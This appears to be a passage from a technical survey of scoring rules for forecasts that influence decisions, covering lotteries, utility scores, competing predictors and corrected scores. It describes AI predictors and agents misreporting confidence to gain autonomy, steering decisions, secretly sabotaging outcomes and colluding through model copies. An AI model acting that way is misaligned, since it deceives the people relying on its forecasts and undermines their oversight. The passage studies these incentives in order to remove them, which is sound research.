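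Traders in a market have a slightly different incentive, because they earn money by improving on the previous forecast. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader believes that solar's chance is only one third and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change that forecast. If the trader also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast. The trader gains by steering the company towards the action that earlier traders misjudged,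 whether or not it is the more predictable one.

The lies so far have concerned actions that the decision maker rejects, but the second theorem of Boeken and colleagues shows that the forecast for the chosen action can be false too. Suppose an investor backs a start-up if its reported chance of making money is at least 10 per cent, because a success would pay so well, and otherwise buys a fund that makes money half the time. The start-up's true chance is 3 per cent. Under the Brier score, an honest expert averages −0.25, since the investor buys the fund. An expert who reports 10 per cent averages −0.034, because the start-up's failure is easy to predict and the exaggeration lowers the average score for the start-up forecast by only 0.0049.

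The theorem applies to any scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, that can give a wrong forecast of an easy target a better score than a correct forecast of a hard one. For each such rule, some way of choosing actions makes a false forecast the best report, even if the target is forecast-invariant. Choosing actions partly at random doesn't prevent this if the scoring rule stays the same.

Two classic solutions are to make forecasters' payment depend on how likely the decision maker was to take the action, and to design the payment for one particular way of choosing. Boeken and colleagues also discuss making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game and scoring them on an estimate of the divergence.

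### Taking every action with some probability

In Chen and colleagues' design, the decision maker reads the forecasts, gives every action a probability above zero, draws one at random, and pays forecasters the ordinary score divided by the probability of drawing that action.

Suppose that in Othman and Sandholm's example the better-looking action gets a probability of 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. The lottery does little by itself. If the decision maker pays the log score without dividing it, honesty averages −0.687 and talking action 1 down to 0.2 averages −0.580, so lying still pays. With the division, the honest expert averages

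0.95 × (−0.693/0.95) + 0.05 × (−0.562/0.05) = −1.255

The probabilities cancel, so the average score is the same as if the decision maker had taken both actions and scored both forecasts. An expert who reports 0.2 for action 1 averages −0.916 on that forecast and −0.562 on the other, for a total of −1.479. The lie still leads the decision maker to take action 2 nineteen times in twenty, but the expert no longer gains from that and instead loses 0.223, the divergence between the reported 0.2 and the true 0.5.

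Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have a reason to prepare evenly if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

They also prove that a decision market cannot give strict incentives for honesty without such a lottery. If the decision maker would never take a certain action after some set of forecasts, two traders who disagree only about that action have the same expected score for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports differ. With a single expert there can be exceptions, but only for forecasts arbitrarily close to others where the decision maker must give every action a nonzero probability.

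The probabilities can be as lopsided as the decision maker likes. Traders don't have to know them in advance, as long as they trust that none will be zero. A lottery that depends only on the forecasts also prevents hidden common causes, since officials with private hospital reports could no longer act on those reports.

The drawback is that the decision maker sometimes has to take an action that looks bad. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875, which might be acceptable in exchange for honest advice. It would be unacceptable if one of the actions were a medical treatment that the forecasts showed to be deadly. The commitment to the lottery may also not be credible, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Once the forecasts are in, the decision maker has an incentive to skip the lottery and take the action that looks best, and an expert who expects this has the original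 incentive to lie.

Making bad actions rarer makes the payments vary more. If the good action is taken with probability 0.95 and the bad one with probability 0.05, the honest expert gets −0.73 nineteen times in twenty, and otherwise either −5.75 or −27.7. The standard deviation is 3.1, more than twice the size of the average payment. If the bad action's probability is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 23. An AI trained on such scores would need far more examples to learn which forecasts were good.

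The decision maker also needs to know the probabilities to divide by them. A committee that decides by discussion can't supply them. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the inverse probability would also work, but that it is unclear whether one exists.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the scheme to ordinary trading, where people buy securities instead of stating probabilities. A security on the success of action 2 pays out only if the decision maker takes action 2 and it succeeds. It then pays $1 divided by the probability of taking the action, which is $20 if that probability is 0.05. A trader who thinks action 2 would succeed with probability 0.25 values the security at 0.05 × 0.25 × $20 = $0.25, so its price can still be read as a probability of success.

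The expected payoffs are the same as in the score-based market, but the actual payoffs can differ. Traders pay up front for their securities on every action and can lose no more than they paid. In the score-based market, a trader who had worsened a forecast could owe twenty times the ordinary loss if the lottery picked the unlikely action.

There is some evidence that learning systems respond to these incentives. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated agents advised a decision maker who had to choose between two urns and wanted a "red" one. Each agent received a private signal about the urns, revised the forecasts in turn, and adjusted how it reported to increase its score. With the lottery and the divided scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always picked the best-looking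 urn, they developed manipulative ways of reporting, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, these agents pursued the incentive, even though nobody had programmed them to manipulate. Both the agents and the setting were very simple.

If there are several forecasters, their uncertainty about one another can replace the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) designs payments for community members who tell a small lender how likely their neighbours are to repay. It first describes how a recommender can earn more by misreporting when reports arrive in sequence. The lender has one loan to give, and the current forecasts for two borrowers are 0.8 and 0.6. A recommender who believes the true figures are 0.9 and 0.89 earns more by leaving the first forecast alone and raising the second to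 0.89. The second borrower then gets the loan, and the recommender is paid for a correction of 0.29 instead of 0.1.

York and colleagues have all the recommenders report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. As far as each recommender knows, any of the borrowers might get the loan, so any of the forecasts might be tested. This uncertainty, together with payments adapted from auction theory, gives each recommender a strict incentive to report honestly, even though the lender always picks the borrowers who look best. The method doesn't help a decision maker who consults only one expert, because that expert knows exactly how the report will affect the decision.

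### Paying for results

The decision maker can avoid the lottery by giving the expert a share in the results. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest that the energy company could offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which investment to make. The expert would recommend the one with the higher expected profit, and the company could always follow the advice.

A utility score pays the expert the decision maker's own utility from the action and its outcome. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that this score is proper, and Boeken and colleagues restate the result as their third theorem. The result assumes a forecast-invariant target and a decision maker who takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. In the running example, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an honest expert earns 0.5 on average, while one who understates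 action 1's chance of success earns 0.25. The expert is still rewarded for influencing the decision, but now earns the most when the decision maker takes the better action.

The utility score gives experts little reason to be accurate. An expert who reports 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2 also earns 0.5, because the decision maker still takes action 1. The expert would earn the same with any other pair of forecasts that ranks action 1 higher.

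In their fourth theorem, Boeken and colleagues reward the expert with the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score for the chosen action's forecast. The utility and the score must both lie between 0 and 1, and Δ must be a known amount smaller than the difference between any two actions' expected utilities. The score rewards an exact forecast for the chosen action, but Δ keeps it too small to make steering towards a worse action worthwhile. In the example, the two expected utilities differ by 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2.

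The table gives the expert's average payment under five schemes. The last one uses the Brier score plus 1, a sum that always lies between 0 and 1.

| Payment | Honest report | Action 1 reported as 0.2 | Action 1 reported as 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, best-looking action taken | −0.693 | −0.562 | −1.204 |
| Log score with lottery | −0.687 | −0.580 | −1.172 |
| Log score with lottery, divided by probability | −1.255 | −1.479 | −1.766 |
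| Utility | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Utility plus 0.2 × (Brier + 1) | 0.650 | 0.413 | 0.618 |

Honesty is strictly best only under the divided log score and the combined payment in the last row. The combined payment needs no lottery, but it doesn't reward accuracy about the rejected action, so an expert who reports 0.1 for action 2 instead of 0.25 earns the same. Boeken and colleagues generalise another result of Othman and Sandholm to show that no proper rule can fix this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

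If the only outcomes are success and failure, the decision maker doesn't need to know a gap between the actions. With a utility of 1 for success, adding the full Brier score gives a best expected payment of q − q(1 − q) = q², where q is the chosen action's chance of success. This rises with q from 0 to 1, so the expert always does best when the decision maker takes the action more likely to succeed. The same bonus of 1 gave the software assistant a reason to push its user towards X, but here the bonus is useful because the decision maker wants success. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't exclude this payment rule, because it treats success and failure differently.

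With three or more outcomes the gap is necessary, because two actions can be almost equally good but differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose plan A always yields a utility of 0.5, while plan B yields 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0, so plan B's expected utility is higher by 0.01. The expert's reward is the utility plus 0.05 times a quadratic score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expert expects a reward of 0.550 from plan A and about 0.548 from plan B, and so steers the decision maker towards the worse plan. A smaller weight on the score would fix this case, but for any fixed weight there are plans close enough in value that the expert would still favour the worse one.

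Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a general limit on what a decision maker can elicit from an expert whose forecasts drive the decision. The decision maker can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected utility of the recommended action, but no other feature of its outcomes. Boeken and colleagues elicit more in their fourth theorem, but only by assuming the gap.

All of these payments require the decision maker to be able to measure their own utility. This is easy for a company that cares only about profit, but much harder if the expert's task is to find out what the decision maker wants. The decision maker could judge the results afterwards instead of writing down a utility function in advance, but then the expert would gain by steering towards whatever gets a favourable judgement.

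Chen and colleagues also show that the method works for anyone who maximises an expected value, but not for someone who would strictly prefer a coin toss between two actions to either action alone. The method is designed for a single expert, and they leave open how to divide the credit among several.

### Experts with interests of their own

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who cares about the decision as well as the payment, in a setting where the decision cannot affect the event being forecast. A mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor chooses the hall when the reported chance of rain is at least 40 per cent, and that choosing the hall is worth 0.1 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. The forecaster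 will then report 40 per cent whenever the true chance is between about 8 and 40 per cent, because the misreport lowers the expected score by less than 0.1.

Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the forecaster receives an ordinary score minus their private benefit from whichever decision the mayor makes. The benefit cancels out, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. The mayor has to know how large the benefit is to apply this rule. If the mayor has only a rough idea, Boutilier's results still put limits on how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor will lose.

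Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study the same conflict in AI agents that report their confidence before acting. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to make a change without human approval only if it reports high confidence. Its reward combines a proper score for the confidence report, with weight w_C, and a reward for carrying out the task, with weight w_A. Suppose the probability of approval equals the reported confidence r, the task reward is 1, and the true chance of success is p. Under the Brier score, the agent maximises −w_C(r − p)² + w_A r, apart from a constant, so its best report is

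r = p + w_A/(2w_C)

unless that exceeds 1. If the accuracy weight is ten times the task weight, the agent overstates its confidence by five percentage points. Overseers would need many observations to notice a small exaggeration, and the number required grows roughly fourfold each time the exaggeration halves.

Dividing the score by a probability doesn't help, because the agent's stake comes from doing the task, not from a payment the designer can rescale. Boutilier's compensation would cancel the stake, but also the agent's reward for doing the task well. Lovén and colleagues show that an agent can be helpful and honest about its confidence if it gives up some autonomy and asks for permission when unsure.

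They also tested their predictions on language models using best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results from 540 configurations supported all five of their hypotheses, as did repeat tests on two more families of open-weight models. Because this method uses the reward directly to select answers, the experiment shows which reports earn the highest reward, but not how quickly a model would learn to make them in training.

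An expert may also be able to influence an action's result by means other than the forecast. Chen and colleagues assume that this cannot happen, and their lottery does not protect against it. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove that the best expected reward is a convex function of the expert's private information in a broad class of truthful schemes, including scores for forecasts that guide decisions. As with an ordinary forecast, this convexity gives the expert a stake in how predictable the result is, and here that applies to every action, even though the divided score makes the expert indifferent to which action the decision maker takes.

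In the running example, an expert who could secretly make action 2 certain to fail would raise their average divided log score from −1.255 to −0.693. The gain would be the same no matter how rarely the decision maker took action 2. Under the utility score, the expert would gain nothing from this sabotage but would gain from making action 1 succeed by any means, including ones the decision maker would never have approved.

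## Can competition or a corrected score cancel the reward for influence?

Under the Brier and log scores, an honest forecaster prefers some actions to others only because of the entropy term. The lottery and the utility score leave that term in the payment and work around it, while two later constructions remove it. Hudson subtracts the score of a rival who forecasts the same outcome, which cancels the entropy term. Boeken and colleagues estimate the term from repeated outcomes and subtract the estimate. Either method makes a fully informed forecaster indifferent between targets, but both have problems when a forecaster knows more about some targets than others.

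### Paying the difference between two scores

Hudson's decision maker asks two or more predictors for a forecast for every action, takes one action, and pays each predictor its own score on that action minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the first one's expected payment is

S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q)

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and q is the true probability. If the second predictor is honest, this equals minus the first predictor's divergence. The most it can earn is zero, whatever q is.

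In Othman and Sandholm's problem, where action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, two honest predictors get equal scores whichever action is taken. Subtracting each predictor's score from the other's therefore leaves both with 0, which removes the gain of 0.131 that gave a single expert a reason to steer the choice of action.

Lying now lowers a predictor's score. Under Hudson's main decision rule, optimistic-max, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. If one predictor understates action 1 as 0.2, the decision maker uses the honest rival's 0.5 and still takes action 1. Under the log score, the liar loses 0.223, the divergence between its forecast and the truth. Overstating action 2 as 0.6 does change the decision, but the liar is then scored on that false forecast and loses 0.253.

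Hudson gives a medical example in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A predictor that reports a single number scores best by reporting 70 per cent, so these patients don't get the extra care. A lone predictor that gives conditional forecasts scores best by claiming that the care would be deadlier than doing nothing, because outcomes are easier to predict when the chance of death is 90 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. If it makes the same claim against an honest rival that forecasts 20 per cent, the patients still get the care and the predictor takes a large loss.

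*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) had already used this payment formula, which subtracts the average payment to the other forecasters from each forecaster's own. It was designed to reward the better predictors in settings such as betting and fixed-budget surveys, where forecasts don't change outcomes. Hudson later showed that the same subtraction removes a predictor's stake in a decision.

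The reward has to be the margin between the two scores, because a prize for the higher score would encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to do better than a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. For example, suppose both forecasters know that an event has probability 0.6, and the rival reports 0.6. A report of 0.61 beats the rival whenever the event happens, so it wins 60% of the time, even though it lowers the expected margin by 0.0001 under the Brier score. A developer who compared two predictors on a few forecasts and discarded the one with the worse score would reintroduce this incentive.

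### Why no lie survives

Hudson's central theorem is about equilibria, meaning sets of reports that no predictor could improve on by changing its own report alone. If every predictor knows the true probabilities, then under optimistic-max the decision maker takes the truly best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor reports honestly about that action.

The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected payment in equilibrium is zero. With two predictors, one that expected to lose could copy the other's forecasts and earn zero, so neither can have a negative expected payment in equilibrium. Because the payments sum to zero, both expected payments must then be zero.

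Suppose a predictor makes some action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker will then take an action whose value some predictor has exaggerated. Only the most favourable forecast for that action affects the decision, so another predictor can forecast it truthfully without changing what the decision maker does. The truthful predictor then outscores the exaggerator and expects a positive payment, which contradicts the expected payment of zero.

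Exaggeration is ruled out, so suppose that a predictor understates how good the best action is. Any other predictor can then get the decision maker to take that action by reporting on it honestly, and can again expect a positive payment. That leaves only the case where all the predictors are honest about the best action and the decision maker takes it. This does not contradict Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem, which concerns a single expert.

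Predictors have no incentive to be accurate about actions the decision maker rejects, except that a rival can exploit a very inaccurate report. Suppose one predictor reports 0.01 for action 2 in the running example. The other can report 0.51, which makes the decision maker take action 2, and win by about 0.46 under the log score. Under that score, reports for action 2 between about 0.08 and 0.5 are safe from this attack. Under the Brier score, even a report of 0 is safe. Hudson notes that the choice of scoring rule affects how inaccurate these forecasts can be.

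### Other ways to decide

A decision maker may find it hard to ignore the gloomier of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson proves the same guarantee for a rule called mean-max, which averages the forecasts for each action. The proof assumes two predictors and a decision maker whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. With more predictors, averaging can leave a mistake that no single predictor can correct. Suppose action 1 is better, but ten predictors all report 0.05 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. If one predictor changed its reports to 1 and 0, the averages would be 0.145 and 0.225, and the decision maker would still choose action 2. Hudson shows that the guarantee returns if predictors can act in groups, because a group can correct the error and gain from doing so.

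Another rule, random-max, picks one predictor at random and takes the action that predictor rates highest. This also leads to the best action in every equilibrium, and it works for any number of predictors.

Under Hudson's strictest rule, the decision-maker takes an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. This rewards honesty about every action, but the rule is too fragile to use. If the predictors make even slight errors, they disagree about every action, and the decision-maker chooses without regard to the actions' merits.

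Partial randomisation is more practical. Chen and colleagues' lottery had to include even disastrous actions. With competing predictors, the decision maker can restrict the lottery to actions they would be willing to try if they knew the truth. Under mild conditions on the lottery, predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions. This would be useful for training a model on the predicted results of actions that nobody takes.

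Hudson also proves a converse. If a payment rule treats all outcomes alike and leads the decision maker to the best action with an honest forecast for it, each predictor's payment must be its own score minus the others' average score, plus a constant. Hudson's AAAI version restates the theorem for rules that work whatever the decision maker's preferences, and allows an added amount that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts, so the payments need not sum to zero. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The converse covers only payments based on one action and one outcome, so it does not rule out Boeken and colleagues' method, which uses several outcomes. It also does not rule out utility scores, because they treat outcomes differently.

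Conditional forecasts remove a predictor's influence only if the actions they condition on are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The predictor can still affect what the diner orders, for instance by forecasting a disappointing meal so that they choose something cheap. Asking about every dish prevents this but could mean comparing thousands of actions.

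Hudson's search method splits the actions into two halves, asks the predictors what would happen if the final choice came from each half, keeps the better half and repeats. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. The predictors can work out which action would eventually win within each half, so a forecast for a half is effectively a forecast for its best action, and the incentive for honesty holds at every step. A single comparison can be enough if the decision maker first asks a predictor which action they will take, then compares that action with all the others as a group.

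### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the payment rule on small neural networks. Eight variables described each situation, and the decision maker had eight actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. Another network with random weights set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The decision maker had a randomly generated utility function and was more likely to take actions with higher forecast utility.

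Hudson trained the models on the log score and deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision when computing the gradient, the signal that adjusts a model's weights. A model could therefore learn to steer the decision if that raised its score.

The first experiment compared three kinds of training. Some models trained on their own score alone. Others competed with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The rest competed with a second forecast from the same model, which differed slightly because of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network.

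The models without competition became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they pushed the decision towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off at the same point. With either form of competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. Hudson reports that the differences from the models without competition were statistically significant.

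The steering problem got worse as training went on. The less accurate a model's forecast for an action, the more the model gained from keeping the decision maker away from that action. This also reduced the model's incentive to correct the forecast, if a more accurate one would make the action more attractive.

In the second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition between two dropout forecasts reduced steering faster and further than blocking the gradient through the decision, and the difference was statistically significant. Competition with an identical copy did about as well as blocking the gradient, because the two methods adjust the weights in nearly the same way. Hudson found no major changes after averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score, adding more predictors or pretraining the models on historical data.

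The experiments show that the payment rule works when manipulation comes through the gradient, but in that case a developer can also block the gradient. Competition would be more useful against a model that searches for high-scoring forecasts. Hudson lists this as one of the dangers, but the experiments did not include such a model.

Hudson suggests that the dropout version did better because slight differences between the forecasts gave the more accurate predictor an incentive to have its action chosen. This incentive helped to undo old mistakes in the toy environment, but the payment rule was supposed to remove incentives to influence the decision.

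### When one predictor knows more

Suppose one predictor knows the true probabilities in the running example, 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Its rival wrongly believes they are 0.4 and 0.45, and reports this honestly. If the informed predictor reports the truth, the decision maker takes action 1, and the informed predictor earns 0.020 under the log score for knowing slightly more about that action than its rival. If it instead repeats the rival's 0.4 for action 1 and tells the truth about action 2, the rival's 0.45 makes action 2 look best, so the decision maker takes action 2 and the informed predictor earns 0.086.

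The manipulation halves the chance of success. It would be hard to detect because the informed predictor's forecast for the action taken is exactly right, and the exaggerated forecast that led to the decision came from its honest rival.

More generally, an honest predictor's expected reward equals its rival's divergence on the action taken. The predictor therefore gains by steering towards whichever action the rival predicts worst. The rival would gain by steering away from that action, but it can't identify its own errors.

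Hudson explicitly assumes equal information and says that relaxing this assumption is the main theoretical task ahead. *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, Hudson's project page on the funding platform Manifund, lists this as the only hoped-for result that the project did not achieve. It adds that the experimental results held even when the predictors had different information. The example above shows that the incentive to steer remains in such cases, so the experiment suggests only that these small models did not act on it.

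Secret power over an outcome is also a kind of unequal information. Suppose a predictor can make action 1 fail without its rival knowing. The rival reports 0.5, so the decision maker takes action 1. The saboteur reports 0, makes the action fail, and wins 0.693. If both predictors knew about the sabotage, both would report 0 and neither would gain. Competition therefore creates a reward for making outcomes harder for a rival to predict, even though it removes the reward for making them easier for everyone to predict.

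### Copies and collusion

An obvious way to get two predictors with the same information is to use two copies of one model. This works if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, as the frozen copy's was in Hudson's training. But a copy might instead reason that the other will give the same forecast it does. Two identical forecasts always earn zero, however inaccurate they are, so a copy that reasons this way has no incentive to be accurate or to manipulate the decision.

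Collusion can't raise the predictors' total payment, since the total is always zero. It can still serve predictors who care about something besides their payment. If both want the decision maker to take action 2, both can report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The decision maker then takes action 2, and each predictor earns zero. Either could earn 0.223 by breaking the agreement and telling the truth about action 1, so the agreement holds only if they value action 2 more than that or trust each other.

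Using two copies of one model makes the equal-information assumption more plausible, but it also makes collusion easier, because copies are especially likely to share an outside interest and to guess correctly what the other will do. Two independently developed models would be less able to collude, but the equal-information assumption would be less plausible for them.

### Subtracting the unpredictability

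Boeken and colleagues need only one forecaster. Its loss is the divergence between its forecast and the distribution that results from the forecast, so a correct forecast has zero loss however unpredictable the target is. They estimate this gap from repeated outcomes, whereas Chan's scheme needed an auditor to judge it.

Suppose an action leads to success in a share p̂ of n cases, and the forecast was f. For the Brier score, the estimated divergence is

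(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

With 7 successes in 10 cases and a forecast of 0.6, this gives

(0.7 − 0.6)² − (0.7 × 0.3)/9 = 0.01 − 0.0233 = −0.0133

The subtraction is necessary because the observed share varies by chance. Even a perfect forecast will usually miss it by a little, and the expected squared error is the entropy term divided by n. With ten cases and no subtraction, a tenth of the entropy term would remain in the penalty, and the forecaster would still gain a little by steering towards predictable actions.

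The estimate can be negative even though the true squared gap can't be. The expected estimate for a perfect forecast has to be zero, so negative estimates must balance the positive ones that arise by chance. In the example, if the true probability were 0.6, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a value of −0.0133 would be quite ordinary.

The formula is easier to understand with only two outcomes. If y₁ and y₂ are each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it simplifies to

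(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)

This is the product of the two forecast errors. If the outcomes are independent and both have probability q, the product averages (q − f)², which equals the divergence. One success and one failure always give a negative product. With more outcomes, the formula gives the average of this product over all pairs.

Boeken and colleagues prove that any unbiased estimate of the divergence, however noisy, gives the right incentive to a forecaster who maximises the expected score. They also provide an estimator for continuous outcomes, such as temperatures. In simulations with 2 to 46 cases, their Brier estimator was unbiased, as predicted, while a simpler, uncorrected version was biased at small sample sizes.

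Noise matters more when an AI has to learn from these scores. A forecast error of 0.1 worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, while the score's standard deviation with ten cases is several times larger. The AI would need many such scores in training to detect the error.

### What the corrected score fixes

The method fixes two failures described earlier. The expert now receives a penalty of 0.0049 for exaggerating the start-up's chance of success from 3 to 10 per cent, and no penalty for the honest forecasts.

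In the bank run example, the AI now receives a penalty of 0.0029 for announcing that a run is certain and no penalty for any of the three accurate forecasts. This works without forecast-invariance because Boeken and colleagues' theorem only requires that some correct forecast exists.

The AI is now indifferent among the three accurate forecasts, so it has no reason to prefer the harmless one to the one that makes a bank run very likely. Heitzig's set-valued forecasts are one way to choose among them.

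A forecaster under the corrected score can also lie about actions that the decision maker rejects without lowering its expected payment. The table uses the Brier score to compare expected payments in the running example. The competing predictor faces an honest rival under optimistic-max.

| Payment | Honest report | Action 1 reported as 0.2 | Action 2 reported as 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
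| Brier score minus the rival's | 0 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Minus the estimated divergence | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

Understating action 1 no longer raises the forecaster's score under the correction, but it doesn't lower it either, because the decision maker takes the worse action and the forecaster's report on that action is correct. A forecaster with even a slight outside interest in action 2 could therefore steer the decision without lowering its score.

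Boeken and colleagues note that the score becomes strictly proper if every action has some chance of being taken. This brings back the lottery, with its occasional bad actions, but the decision maker no longer has to divide by the probabilities or even know them. This would suit a committee that decides by discussion.

### The need for a second outcome

The corrected score needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, since with only one the formula divides by zero. No other formula could remove the need for a second outcome, because the expected value of any score based on one outcome is linear in q for a given forecast, while the entropy term is curved.

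*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies what extra observations make it possible to elicit. No scoring formula based on one outcome can elicit a distribution's variance, but a formula based on two independent outcomes can, because half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average. For a yes-or-no event, that variance is the Brier score's entropy term.

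A hospital that gives the same forecast for many similar patients could collect enough outcomes, but a government that asks once about the effects of a war could not. The outcomes must also come from cases given the same forecast, because a different forecast might change the probability.

The outcomes must also be independent. If two patients catch the same infection, their outcomes will tend to match, and the formula will count some of the random variation they share as forecasting error. With a correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes, a fifth of the entropy term returns to the penalty. With perfect correlation, the second outcome adds no information and the formula becomes the ordinary Brier score.

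Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest that nearby data points can replace repeated observations when estimating a variance. Using this method to score forecasts could create a new reward for influence. Suppose the software assistant from the opening example gives one forecast for two similar users, each of whom would choose option X with probability 0.5. If it pushes one of them to 0.9 and the other to 0.1 and reports 0.5, the expected errors are 0.4 and −0.4. The expected penalty is their product, −0.16. It would have been 0 without the influence, so the assistant improves its score by 0.16 by making the users differ.

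### Learning and steering

The corrected score makes every known target equally good, but it still rewards learning. The earlier point that a forecaster needs a curved G to have a reason to learn applies to scores that use one outcome, and the corrected score uses two. In the earlier example, the assistant's two groups of users have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the score uses two independent choices by the same user, an assistant that can't tell the groups apart reports 0.5 and has an expected penalty of 0.16, while one that learns to tell them apart has an expected penalty of zero. Sending a message that moves a user's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't improve the expected score, because the assistant can forecast correctly either way.

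This depends on which outcomes the designer treats as repeats. If the two choices came from two users picked at random, they would be independent with an average probability of 0.5. A report of 0.5 would then have no expected penalty, and the score would not reward the assistant for learning about the groups.

Boeken and colleagues assume, like Hudson, that a forecaster knows the true probabilities. If it doesn't, a penalty for ignorance gives it a reason to avoid targets it doesn't understand. Suppose it knows that action 2 succeeds with probability 0.25 but thinks that action 1's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If it honestly reports 0.5 for action 1, the decision maker takes that action, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.04. If it instead reports 0.2, the decision maker takes action 2 and the penalty is zero. The lie therefore gains the forecaster 0.04, compared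 with 0.0625 under the ordinary Brier score, so in this case the correction removes only about a third of the reward for steering.

Hudson's competition handles this case better if both predictors are equally unsure. Both report 0.5 for action 1, their scores cancel, and neither gains from influencing which action the decision maker takes. But if one predictor investigates and finds that the true probability is 0.7, its expected score under the Brier rule is 0.04 if the decision maker takes action 1 and zero if the decision maker takes action 2. The reward for investigating therefore also gives it an incentive to steer the decision maker toward action 1.

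## Does it help to train a predictor as if its target were fixed?

Lotteries, utility scores, competition and estimated divergences all change the forecaster's reward. A designer can instead keep an ordinary scoring rule and change how the forecaster learns. In standard machine learning, a model makes a prediction, an outcome occurs, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that it would have predicted that outcome better. The algorithm treats the outcome as given, even if the prediction helped to cause it, and never compares the outcomes that different predictions would have caused.

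Take the event whose true probability is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6) after a forecast of p. An expert who chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)) under the Brier score reports 0.65, although the only fixed point is 0.6. Now suppose a predictor starts at 0.9 and, after each round of many events, adopts the frequency it has just observed. Its forecasts are

0.9, 0.675, 0.619, 0.605, 0.601, …

Each round leaves the predictor a quarter as far from 0.6 as it was before. A predictor that started at 0.65 would also move to 0.6, even though this lowers its average score by 0.00125.

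### Optimal and stable predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave names to these two results. A model is performatively optimal if it scores best when we judge every model on the data it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model would score better on the data that this model brings about. For a forecast p, this means:

- optimal: p maximises S(p, f(p))
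- stable: r = p maximises S(r, f(p)) over all reports r

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The proof takes two lines:

With f(p) held constant, S(r, f(p)) is highest only at r = f(p).

So p is stable exactly when p = f(p).

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stable or optimal models. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) object that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that find the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense if the loss measures something the user wants less of, such as money lost on bad loans, but not if the user wants accurate information. The choice matters less when the model has only a weak effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are then close together, provided the loss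 function is curved enough. In general, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly to the model. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, their condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1.

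Without such a condition, retraining can cycle forever. In one of their examples, the event never happens after a forecast of at least one half and always happens after a lower one, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. As in the epidemic example, there is no fixed point.

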